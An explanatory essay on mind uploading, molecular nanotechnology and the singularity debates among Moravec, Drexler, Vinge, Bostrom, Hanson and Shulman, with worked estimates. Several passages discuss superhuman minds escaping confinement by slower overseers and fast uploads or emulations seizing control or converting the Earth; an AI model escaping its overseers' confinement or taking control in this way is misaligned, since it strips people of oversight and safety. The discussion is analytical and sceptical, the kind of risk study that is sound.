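# Brain emulation and replacement by nanotechnology, and the catastrophes or post-human futures it might bring

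## Molecular machines, uploading and the singularity

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of making a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Molecular nanotechnology, also hypothetical, is the ability to build machines and materials by precisely controlling where molecules go. During the 1980s and 1990s, a loose group of engineers, philosophers and science-fiction writers combined the two ideas. They proposed that molecular machines would read the brain or replace its cells with artificial ones, and also build computers fast enough to run the result at enormous speed. Some of the group expected this to bring on what the writer Vernor Vinge had named "the singularity", a change after which present ways of predicting the future would fail. Nobody has built such machines or uploaded anyone, so the subject consists of proposals and arguments about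 them.

### One brain, and a machine small enough to read it

Imagine a woman, Ruth, who learned the violin as a child. Her brain contains tens of billions of neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and, when the combined signal is strong enough, fire a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called an axon. The pulse arrives at synapses, the junctions where a neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical across a tiny gap. Some synapses push the receiving neuron towards firing and others hold it back. Their strengths change with experience, so Ruth was adjusting synapses every time she practised a scale. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his case for uploading on this picture, writing in *After Life* (1989) that the information an animal learns resides in alterable connections between its cells. If so, a sufficiently detailed record of Ruth's neurons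 and connections would include her violin playing, though it is much harder to say how detailed that record would have to be.

Recording all that inside living tissue would take very small tools. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility of engineering at the molecular scale in an after-dinner talk in 1959, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler devoted a book to it, *Engines Of Creation*, in 1986. Drexler opened the first chapter with a remark that protein engineering was the first major step towards molecular engineering in general. He argued that all technology arranges atoms, and that the same atoms make soil or strawberries depending on their arrangement, but that our methods of arranging them were still primitive.

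His remedy was the assembler, a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules and press them into place. An assembler would use position and mechanical force to control which bonds form, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules meet at random in a solution. The force could also supply the energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a popular account from the organisation that Drexler co-founded, compares molecular manufacturing to an automated factory full of conveyor belts and swinging robot arms. As evidence that such machines are possible, Drexler (2006), in *Engines of creation 2.0*, pointed to the molecular machines in living cells, the complex molecules that chemists can synthesise, and the principles of physics.

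An assembler could also build more assemblers. Without that ability the idea would have little practical use, because one molecular machine working alone would take far too long to make anything visible, while a population that kept doubling would soon be able to manufacture on an industrial scale. Drexler did not promise a machine that could make anything at all, though readers often thought he did. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his caveat that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and notes that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading.

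Such machines might also be used in uploading. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the debates of the 1990s, describes three steps. First, someone scans the brain in enough detail, perhaps with molecular robots that take it apart as they go, or by cutting it into thin slices for automatic microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with computational models of the different types of neuron. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure. If it worked on Ruth, her memories and personality would exist as software, which could drive a robot body or live in a virtual world. Bostrom's account mentions molecular machines only in the first step, where microscopes are an alternative, but they could also contribute indirectly by helping to build the computer.

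### From *Engines of Creation* to *Extropy*

Drexler had described the tools, and Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*, gave people a reason to use them on themselves. Moravec expected robots to match and then surpass human intelligence within about half a century, and he was disappointed by the prospect of merely watching them. Long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if we spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He argued that genetic engineering would not close the gap, because people would still be made of protein and think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second. Putting a human brain into a robot body would not close it either, because the brain would be just as slow. He concluded that the mind had to leave the brain, and he imagined a robot surgeon that replaces the brain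 with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake.

Moravec also estimated how powerful a computer the patient would need. The retina sends the brain a million results about ten times a second. Computer-vision programs of the day needed at least 100 instructions for each comparable result, so the retina did work equivalent to a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions a second. Computing costs were falling a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a supercomputer would reach this speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

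He was, if anything, too cautious about speed, because supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second soon after 2000. But that figure is for a machine that does the brain's work using efficient programs. An emulation that reproduces each of Ruth's neurons, with whatever inefficiency evolution left in them, may need far more.

*Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988, brought the two literatures to the same readers. Reboil's *Extropy* page, a wiki index of its contents, lists 17 issues up to 1996. The second carried a review of *Mind Children*, and later ones ran articles on uploading by David Ross and Ralph Merkle alongside pieces on nanocomputers and nanotechnology news. The magazine's most consequential contribution was probably an economic analysis, *If Uploads Come First*, in which the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned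 to upload themselves before they learned to build human-level artificial intelligence. He foresaw a transition, possibly a sharp one, to a world that uploads dominate. Uploads could reproduce fast and cheaply, so wages would fall even as total wealth rose, and Darwinian selection would again become a powerful force on human values. Hanson thus treated uploading as something that happens to a whole population, whereas Moravec had treated it as something that a person does for herself.

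The argument continued between issues on an email list, the Extropians, which began about 1991. More told a subscriber in August 1996 that no archive existed for its first five years. Bostrom remembers that the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were ahead of anything in print.

### What Vinge meant by the singularity

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." A slightly revised version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in a magazine that winter. In both, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005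 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word "singularity" in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann and wrote of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism he called the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better one. Vinge combined the two ideas and insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essential part. Without it, he thought, technical progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

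Vinge argued by analogy with the past. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Minds that run such trials faster still should outpace us in the same way, and they could also work on making better minds, on an even shorter timescale. Vinge concluded that our old models of the future would then be useless. Asked what would happen a month or a day after the event, he replied that he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind.

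Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers close enough to make the user superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He did not list uploading, although he cited both Drexler and Moravec, but it is relevant to his distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. If Ruth's upload ran a million times faster than her brain, she would have more than eleven days to think in each second of the world's time. She would still be Ruth, with the same ideas and blind spots. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and Bostrom later called it "weak superintelligence". "Strong superhumanity" would mean a better kind of mind, which speed alone might never produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach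 any human insight.

Vinge worried about even the weak kind of superhuman machine, and he disagreed with Drexler's argument that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and he had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He also did not expect governments to hold the technology back, since every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

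Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, participants generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological material, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually believe, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If that group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity not to arrive.

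He thought the posthuman era, the time after beings far beyond human capacity take over, could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility. Another, perhaps more frightening to him, was a world that still used human-level minds as components in the lower workings of larger minds. In the best case he could describe, humans themselves became the superhuman beings and treated those who stayed behind kindly.

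### The debate of 1998 and the popular version

By 1998 "singularity" had come to mean so many things that Hanson (1998) tried to clarify it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He complained that conversations about it were too broad to examine any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, but not Drexler or Moravec. Vinge replied to each commenter, and from 6 to 20 September the discussion moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join.

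In his replies to critics, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it refers to a place where a smooth, simple model fails, and he did not mean that anything would become infinite. The most common objection was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, who held that a human-level mind could understand higher ones at least in outline. He still expected the change to be extremely fast, but hoped for a slow one because it would be safer.

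Vinge conceded to Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, because design problems would grow too complex for human designers and progress would level off. Drexler's assemblers would speed up manufacturing but not thinking. In *Singularity*, a post to the list that same week, Bostrom (1998) proposed uploads as a solution, because assemblers would make fast uploads possible and fast uploads would do the designing.

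The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a mass audience. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) treated the merging of human and machine as the essence of the singularity. The book has sections on scanning the brain with "nanobots" and on uploading it, and forecasts intelligence trillions of times more powerful than today's. Kurzweil describes an era that people enter by adding machinery to themselves, rather than an event that may happen to them, as in Vinge, and his tone is far more optimistic. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

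### Copying, moving, replacing and altering

Much of this writing runs together four different things that might happen to Ruth.

If a machine scans a violinist's brain without harming it and a computer runs the result, she has been copied. Both she and the upload, who remembers learning to play the violin, have a claim to her name, and their memories diverge from that moment. The upload is a program, so it is easy to copy again. Moravec imagined several versions of a person running at once, with others stored on tape in case of accidents. Each backup would lack whatever had happened since it was recorded.

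If uploading moved Ruth, there would still be one Ruth, in a different place. Bostrom's three steps do not move her, since a scan yields data and a computer runs the data. In a draft of answers to common questions that he posted to the list, Bostrom (1998) defined uploading as "transferring a mind" to a computer, but he went on to describe a way of copying one. His case for calling this a transfer is conditional, since he said that people who think their essence is information *might* regard their identity as preserved. Destructive scanning, which takes the brain apart to read it, ensures that only one Ruth remains but doesn't show that she is the same Ruth. Moravec's own example shows how little separates moving from copying. A traveller beams her mind to a distant star and back. If her body lies dormant meanwhile, she has been on a trip, but if it stays awake, there are two of her.

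In gradual replacement, machines swap Ruth's neurons for artificial equivalents a few at a time while her brain keeps working. She stays where she is, and no second Ruth appears at any stage. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes this route from scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer, and treats enhancement as a further step. Moravec's surgery combines the two routes. It replaces the brain piece by piece, but the new parts are programs in a computer beside the operating table, so the patient ends up in the computer.

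Altering changes what Ruth is like. It can be done without an upload, but a mind in the form of an editable program would be far easier to change than a brain. Moravec thought uploaded people would begin altering themselves almost at once. At a thousand times her old speed, Ruth waits several subjective minutes for a dropped cup to reach the floor, so she turns down her capacity for boredom. Her thoughts grow longer and need more short-term memory. A month now holds nearly a century of experience, so she enlarges her long-term memory too. Then she begins to exchange memories and skills with other people, until most of what she remembers happened to somebody else. Every step is voluntary and looks sensible when she takes it, but very little of Ruth may be left at the end. Vinge saw the same difficulty in immortality. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating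 tape loop, while one that grows enough may feel no kinship with the person it used to be.

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. Ruth could die even if the copy of her is perfect, and if she does survive, she may later edit herself until she is unrecognizable. Uploading therefore raises several questions besides whether it is possible. Someone would have to build the machines, know how much of her brain they must record, and then find out whether the result is faithful. The upload's own assurance that it is Ruth would not settle this, since a subtly wrong copy would give the same assurance. Whether the original Ruth is still alive is a separate question, and better instruments may not answer it. Other people could be uploaded too, which raises the question of what happens to everyone else, including those who never agreed to any of it, once some minds can run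 a million times faster than others and copy themselves at will.

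## The argument from molecular manufacturing to a world remade by fast uploads

On 8 September 1998 Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, posted a single paragraph to the Extropians list under the title "The nanotech-uploading argument". It runs from the first assembler to the conversion of the whole planet in six steps:

1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, somebody builds a general assembler.
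2. Assemblers make it possible to upload people.
3. Assemblers also make it possible to build computers that run an upload about a million times faster than a brain.
4. The fast uploads, with a molecular laboratory under their control, design better computers, such as electronic nanocomputers and quantum computers.
5. Given enough raw materials to start with, they build larger and faster computers to run on, and machines that fetch more raw materials.
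6. If they so decide, they turn the Earth into more computers and into launch vehicles for von Neumann probes, which are self-copying spacecraft.

Bostrom's estimate that all this could happen "in less than 24 hours" covers only the period from when the first fast upload is running to the end of step 5. The conversion of the Earth comes afterwards, and he said only that it would be quick. The earlier work on assemblers and scanning could still take decades. The argument also requires a general assembler, and it isn't certain that anyone can build one.

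### Copying a mind without designing one

Most arguments for a singularity assume that somebody will write software more intelligent than the people who wrote it. In 1998 nobody knew how hard that would be. In his replies to commentators that year, Vinge described a future governed by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold gain in hardware then adds the same small increment to what programs can do, and large software projects keep failing because they are too complex. He offered this as a scenario to watch for, without claiming that it was true.

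Bostrom wanted an argument that would hold even in that world. An upload needs no designer, because evolution and a lifetime of learning have already produced the program. Drexler had made the same point in 1986 about artificial intelligence in general. A compiler can translate a program into another language, and a photocopier can reproduce a page, without understanding the content. In the same way, engineers could copy the brain's neural patterns into another medium without knowing how those patterns produce thought. If they got every part right, including how the parts fit together, the whole would be right too.

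Hanson called this "porting", the programmer's word for moving software to a new machine. He argued that it should work because the small units of a brain interact locally and have a limited number of internal states, and the brain as a whole tolerates small disturbances. An adequate model of each unit should therefore exist, though he conceded it might be hard to find.

That concession matters because the argument replaces a problem in software design with one in neuroscience. Somebody still has to learn what a neuron does in enough detail to imitate it, but neuroscientists can work on that by studying neurons, while in 1998 there was no superhuman program to study. This also explains Bostrom's oddly modest conclusion. He claimed to have shown only that the singularity would arrive no later than uploading, and he thought it might well arrive earlier by some other route.

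### What the sugar cube could run

For the third step, Bostrom relied on Drexler, who he said had sketched a mechanical nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. In this design, tiny rods with knobs slide past each other at right angles, and the position of one rod either blocks the next or lets it move. Enough of these blocking points can carry out any logical operation.

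Robert Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the numbers for Drexler's standard design, which nobody has built. Each processor is a cube 400 nanometres on a side that performs about a billion operations a second and uses 60 billionths of a watt. A cube one centimetre across would hold about 16 trillion of them, 25,000 along each edge, and perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations a second. That equals a million brains if one brain needs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Hanson's 1994 estimate for a brain was 10¹⁵, and Moravec's was 10¹³, so Bostrom's claim was cautious by the standards of the time.

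Heat is a bigger problem. Sixteen trillion processors at 60 billionths of a watt each use nearly a megawatt, as much as several hundred electric kettles, in the volume of a sugar cube. Freitas mentions a refrigerant that flows through branching channels at close to the speed of sound. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had imagined a larger device, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, honeycombed with cooling channels. It draws fifteen megawatts, and three tons of water a minute go in cool and come out boiling hot. His figures are consistent, since that much power would warm that much water by about 70 degrees Celsius.

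However, a computer with a million times the brain's processing power does not necessarily run one mind a million times faster. A synapse responds within about a thousandth of a second, which becomes a billionth of a second at a million-fold speed. Each of Drexler's mechanical processors completes only one operation in that time, so it would have a single operation in which to work out the response. Signals would also be too slow. By Freitas's figures, a mechanical signal in diamond travels about ten kilometres a second and crosses the sugar cube in a millionth of a second. A fast nerve signal travels a hundred metres a second and crosses a brain in about 1.5 thousandths of a second, so signal travel would allow a speedup of about 1,500 times. Slower nerve fibres or a smaller cube would allow more, but a purely mechanical machine seems able to speed up one person by thousands of times, with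 capacity left over for hundreds of other people.

Electronic signals remove most of this limit, and Drexler based his case for a million-fold speed on them. He wrote that they travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and that electronic switches respond a hundred million times faster than synapses. A brain-like device could also fit into less than a cubic centimetre, which would shorten the distance its signals travel, so he thought it might run more than ten million times faster than a brain. He lowered the figure to a million because of cooling. Step 3 is therefore defensible on Drexler's assumptions, but only with the electronic machine he described in 1986. Bostrom cited the mechanical one and left electronic nanocomputers for the uploads to invent.

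### A day that lasts 2,700 years

At a million times normal speed, a mind would experience about 2,738 years in one day, which Bostrom rounded down to "more than two thousand". By the same reckoning, Drexler's sapphire block does a year of a human engineer's design work every ten seconds.

But research involves waiting as well as thinking. Suppose that a project would take ordinary people one unit of time, and that a fraction *f* of it consists of things that nobody can hurry, such as a delivery or a slow chemical reaction. The uploads do everything else *s* times faster, so that part shrinks from 1 − *f* to (1 − *f*)/*s*. The total speed-up is therefore

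1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, the second term in the brackets disappears and the result approaches 1/*f*. If 1% of the work runs at ordinary speed, the project finishes about 100 times sooner, and it makes almost no difference whether the uploads think a million times faster or a billion. For a project that would take people 2,738 years, and uploads with a million-fold speed-up, the formula gives these results:

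| Share of work at ordinary speed | Total speed-up | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 274 years |
| 1% | 100 | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.7 years |
| One part in a million | 500,000 | 2 days |
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 day |

A smaller project would be delayed in the same way. If 1% of a century's research consisted of waiting, the uploads would do the rest in 52 minutes but would still have to wait a year.

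Bostrom foresaw the objection and wrote that the uploads would control "a molecular lab at molecular speeds", so they would not need humans to do their trial-and-error testing. If two mechanical arms move their tips at the same speed and one arm is a millionth as long, the shorter arm finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. The Foresight Institute gives the same factor of a million for machines at the nanometre scale. Drexler expected molecular manipulators to make a million motions a second. An upload running a million times faster than a human brain would experience this as one motion a second, about the pace of a person working with her hands.

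Drexler also expected engineers to need fewer experiments. They test a new alloy because they cannot predict which tiny cracks will form when they forge it and bend it ten million times. Assemblers would put every atom where the design requires, so designers could calculate most results and would need tests mainly where basic knowledge was missing or where a test was easier than the calculation. They could easily run a million of these tests at once.

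This is a good reply for step 4. Drexler allowed minutes to build an apparatus the size of a living cell or a nanocomputer. The upload would experience each minute as nearly two years of waiting, but if one round of building and testing took five minutes, a day would still hold 288 rounds, with a million variants in each. Chip companies today wait months for a new round of silicon. Two or three hundred rounds could plausibly take a team from a first nanocomputer to a much better one, provided the assembler worked as claimed.

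Step 5 is harder to defend. The speed advantage comes from small size, so it shrinks as the machinery grows, and a metre-long digger has none. The uploads could instead use vast numbers of tiny machines, but those would have to multiply first. Forty doublings turn one kilogram of machinery into about a billion tonnes. To do this in a day, the machines would have to double in number every 36 minutes, with a constant supply of materials and energy and a way to remove the waste heat.

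Energy is an even tighter limit on step 6. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. At nearly a megawatt per sugar cube, that would power about 185 billion cubes, which would fit in a block less than 60 metres on a side. To turn the rest of the planet into working computers, uploads would have to find other sources of power, use far more efficient designs, or run most of the machines very slowly. These limits wouldn't save the human race, since 185 billion such cubes could run many more minds than have ever lived. But the claim that uploads would "quickly transform Earth" leaves out an engineering problem that fast thinking doesn't remove.

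### One mind against a society

Two days after Bostrom's post, another subscriber, Bryan Moss, objected that computers might be unable to reproduce chaotic activity in the brain. He added that if an upload needed radically different hardware, the usual rules of computer speed might not apply, and it might have to run at human speed. His most interesting objection was that one upload might not be enough, even if it ran fast. He guessed that "a lone human, given all the time in the world", could not recreate what a society has achieved, because the way people communicate may matter as much as the way they think.

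Bostrom had written of running "the best human brains", in the plural, and running many minds is the easy part, because the computing power that runs one mind at a million times normal speed could instead run a thousand minds at a thousand times normal speed. Drexler had already considered teams of minds. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy, who remarked that if engineers can put one mind in a metal skull, they can put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building.

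A thousand copies of one physicist would still lack the diversity of a society, because they would have read the same books and would tend, at least at first, to make the same mistakes. Hanson's 1994 article mentions this as a handicap in work that depends on creativity. To answer Moss, the project would have to scan many people with different training and find ways for them to disagree productively. It would have to do this before the fast day begins, because each hour spent recruiting another volunteer would be more than a century for the minds already running.

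Hanson raised another difficulty for Bostrom's 2,700 years. He suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad in a way we have never seen, or gradually lose the ability to learn. No human mind has been tested beyond about 120 years. The project could restart a worn-out upload from an early backup, but her written notes would be all that remained of her discoveries.

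A large team at moderate speed avoids much of this. A thousand uploads running at a thousand times normal speed still do about 2,700 person-years of work a day, and each ages less than three years. But no line of thought can run for even three years in a single day, so a discovery that needs thirty years of consecutive work would take eleven days. The deadline would move from a day to perhaps some weeks, which is still soon enough to worry people outside.

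Hanson had left the upload argument out of that month's debate because he thought Vinge rejected it, but Vinge replied that he had not dismissed it. He liked that uploading avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine minds impossible. But he thought its most conservative form, in which the mind only runs faster, would give only weak superhumanity, and that even immortal uploads would remain within the limits of their original design. He granted that they would still be superhuman to the outside world.

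Bostrom claimed that weak superintelligence would be "sufficient", so he and Vinge differed less about what uploads could do than about what counts as a singularity. Vinge cared most about the arrival of minds we could not understand, whereas the day Bostrom describes ends with a transformed world, whether or not anyone understands it. Weak superintelligence may also be short-lived, because engineers with centuries of subjective time and complete access to their own working brains would have ample opportunity to experiment on themselves.

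Even so, Vinge does not seem to have thought uploading very likely to come first. When he ranked the possible outcomes in mid-September, he put a very sudden takeoff in widely distributed computer systems at the top. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He did not list uploading, although it was the only scenario under discussion that might avoid this second outcome.

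### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's own version of the upload future depends mainly on copying, and requires neither assemblers nor a million-fold speedup. Each human worker needs about twenty years of childhood and then some years of education. An upload needs training only once, after which the number of trained workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers to run them.

Hanson considered an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it from its earnings. The offer is still attractive after the tenth copy and the thousandth. Even if most uploads refused, the few who accepted could multiply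 until the pay for contract law fell close to the lowest wage that any of them would take. Many of the old contract lawyers would then be out of work, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of her.

Hanson pointed out that an early upload would work mostly with ordinary humans, and on physical processes timed to suit them, so a much faster mind might not be worth the price of the hardware. This is another example of Amdahl's law. Whole communities gain by adopting a higher speed together only when uploads make up much of the economy. Even then, Hanson used a speed of about 260 times normal as an illustration. He chose it to match a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall, which is about 260 times shorter than a person and can therefore move its limbs about 260 times faster. Its brain, built from Drexler's mechanical processors, would use 16 watts and, he said, would glow.

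In 2008 he estimated how fast the economy might then grow, treating farming and industry as two earlier jumps in the world economy's growth rate and asking what a third jump of the same kind would look like. In his answer, which the economics website Econlib (2008) reproduced, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, and an economy that now doubles in about fifteen years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing fifteen years by his multipliers gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. In the two years after that it might grow a million-fold, doubling about every five weeks on average.

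This looks slow compared with the day Bostrom describes. An economy that doubles every month grows by just over 2% in a day, as much as today's economy grows in about half a year. But a million-fold expansion within five years of the first sign is still too fast for most parliaments to respond, and much too fast for anyone to retrain for a new career.

The argument's obvious weakness is that two past jumps are very little evidence from which to predict a third, and they don't show what would cause it. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of the same name, Hanson called this prediction "the straightforward projection of previous historical trends" and then looked for something big enough to cause the jump. He first considered ordinary software. Researchers with at least twenty years in artificial intelligence typically told him that their field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human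 abilities in that time, which implied two to four more centuries. Progress since then has made that estimate untenable, along with his main reason for expecting emulations, or "ems", to arrive first. The economics of copying would still apply to any worker in the form of software. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, wrote in Econlib (2016) that he was willing to grant the technology, but that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous".

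Hanson was consistent in doubting faster scenarios. In the 1998 debate he observed that human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become much faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of growth. Neither fact rules out Bostrom's day, because no earlier computer could replace the people doing the research, but both show that progress has not so far tracked processor speed. Hanson later brought the same scepticism to Drexler, who had written that a revolution in nanotechnology could unfold "at the speed of new digital media". In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared such suddenness to hikers being picked up by a helicopter and set down in a distant valley.

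### The dispute of 2008

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of an upload transition on their blog in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with contributions from the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

Hanson described an expensive, competitive and rather ordinary industry. Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative but cost far too much to run. The group would quickly cut the cost by several powers of ten, after which further savings would come slowly. As soon as an emulation cost less than the wages of some profession, somebody would start selling emulations. Customers and regulators would take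 months or years to adjust. Rivals would learn from leaks, and Hanson could not see how the leading group could be much more than a year ahead.

Shulman thought that the leader would have better things to do than sell. When an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one, the project can use emulated engineers to improve emulations. He described the resulting loop with three quantities. Call the researcher-years already spent on the software *K*, the project's stock of computers *H*, and the number of emulated researchers that one unit of computing can run *E*. The project gains new research at the rate

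d*K*/d*t* = *H* × *E*(*K*)

Each improvement in the software raises *E*, so the same computers can run more researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Shulman argued that steady doubling at a moderate pace would require *E* to depend on *K* in a very specific way, and that suddenly giving a project ten times as many computers would cause immediate explosive growth. A government could supply those computers by handing over the country's server farms. Millions of emulated engineers, copied from the best of the thousands of humans who had worked on the project, would then continue the work.

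The equation is sound, but whether it produces an explosion depends on how *E* responds to *K*. If *E* rises in proportion to *K*, progress is exponential, and with ten times the hardware each doubling takes a tenth as long. If *E* rises as the square of *K*, then *K* goes to infinity in a finite time, which in practice means it grows until the project hits some physical limit. If *E* rises only as the square root of *K*, then *K* grows as the square of time, which is impressive at first, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Hanson's prediction that the easy savings would soon run out assumes something like this last case. Neither man had data, since nobody had an emulation to improve.

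Hanson's formal reply was about opportunity cost. If an emulated engineer costs her owner $10 an hour to run, but a rival would pay $100 an hour to rent her, then the owner gives up that $100 whenever he uses her for his own research. On this view, cheap emulations make their owner rich, but wealth alone doesn't make him better at reducing their cost further. Shulman answered that this assumes the owner is renting them out. While he keeps the design secret, his rivals cannot hire an emulated engineer at any price, so a dollar of research buys him far more than it buys them. Selling would risk the secret and destroy the advantage. Shulman also found it absurd to think that any government that understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

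Shulman's argument seems stronger, but only for as long as the project keeps its emulation secret. At the monthly doubling in Hanson's own figures, an economy grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a year's lead would be decisive if the leader alone were growing that fast. In Hanson's story, though, the lead comes too early to be used this way, while emulations are still expensive, and fast growth begins after they have spread through the whole economy. The disagreement is therefore about whether a project would, or could, keep a working emulation to itself until it was cheap.

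Assemblers would make that much easier, and this is where Bostrom's argument differs most from the 2008 scenarios. Miller expected the first emulation to run on rented computers worth billions of dollars and to think perhaps ten times slower than a person. People would then have years to see cheap, fast emulations coming, and he expected that foresight alone to transform politics and investment. In Bostrom's argument, nanocomputers are ready before the first upload, which therefore runs a million times faster than its makers from the start, on hardware that copies itself, and nobody gets years of warning. Shulman allowed for something similar at a later stage, suggesting that automated molecular factories might double in much less than a week.

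Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's world was "just more of the same but faster", and doubted it would stay that way. He argued that engineers who could make emulation software a thousand times more efficient without driving the emulations insane would understand it well enough to make them more intelligent. Hanson replied that the efficiency gains he expected came from removing unnecessary detail that the first emulations would include out of caution, which requires much less understanding.

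Shulman's last objection was that an economy of copies might not remain stable long enough to produce Hanson's growth. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, working in a Google server farm and specialising in one programming language. A new language comes into use, and copies of Bob, who knows it, do the same work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and face eviction, which means death for a program without savings. They are numerous, skilled and united, and most other emulations expect the same treatment before long. Hanson's owners keep their wealth only if the Alices accept eviction without resisting. Shulman argued that if the owners have a way to ensure this, the same method would give one owner an obedient population large enough to take control of everything else.

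## How molecular machines might scan, replace or rewrite a brain

Bostrom says in one line of his argument that assemblers, once they exist, make it possible to upload people. Molecular machines could do this in several ways. They could take a preserved brain apart and record the pieces, monitor a living brain from inside, or replace its neurons a few at a time. They could also stay in the brain and change its connections, which would alter the person without uploading her. Nobody has built machines that can do any of this, but several writers have published designs with enough numbers to check.

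### Taking a preserved brain apart

Suppose that Ruth, the violinist, has died and technicians have preserved her brain before it could decay. Molecular machines could then take it apart and record where each molecule was. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call this "nanodisassembly". A machine on the exposed surface removes molecules one at a time, identifies each one, and sends its type, position and orientation to another machine that collects the data. The brain has to be kept at a low temperature, because warm molecules would drift away before the machine reached them.

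The most detailed version they found came from Ralph Merkle, who also wrote about uploading for *Extropy*. In 1994 Merkle proposed dividing the brain into 3.2 × 10¹⁵ tiny cubes, each of which a machine would take apart atom by atom over three years. Sandberg and Bostrom give the size of a cube as 0.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but cubes with sides of that length would add up to only about 200 cubic centimetres. Merkle probably meant a volume of 0.4 cubic micrometres, which gives a total of 1,280 cubic centimetres, the size of a human brain. Brain tissue is mostly water, so a cube of that volume contains about 40 billion atoms, and a machine would have to remove a little over 400 a second to finish in three years. That is slow compared with the million motions a second that Drexler expected of molecular manipulators.

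The amount of data is a bigger worry. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so recording even one bit per atom would produce about 100,000 times as many entries as there are image points in a complete electron-microscope scan (roughly 10²¹). The machines would have to summarise as they went, perhaps by recording a protein's type and position rather than its thousands of atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest something similar for microscope images, with software extracting the useful features of each batch and then discarding the raw data. But nanodisassembly would destroy the tissue too, so nobody could go back to correct a mistaken summary, and somebody would have to decide in advance which details matter.

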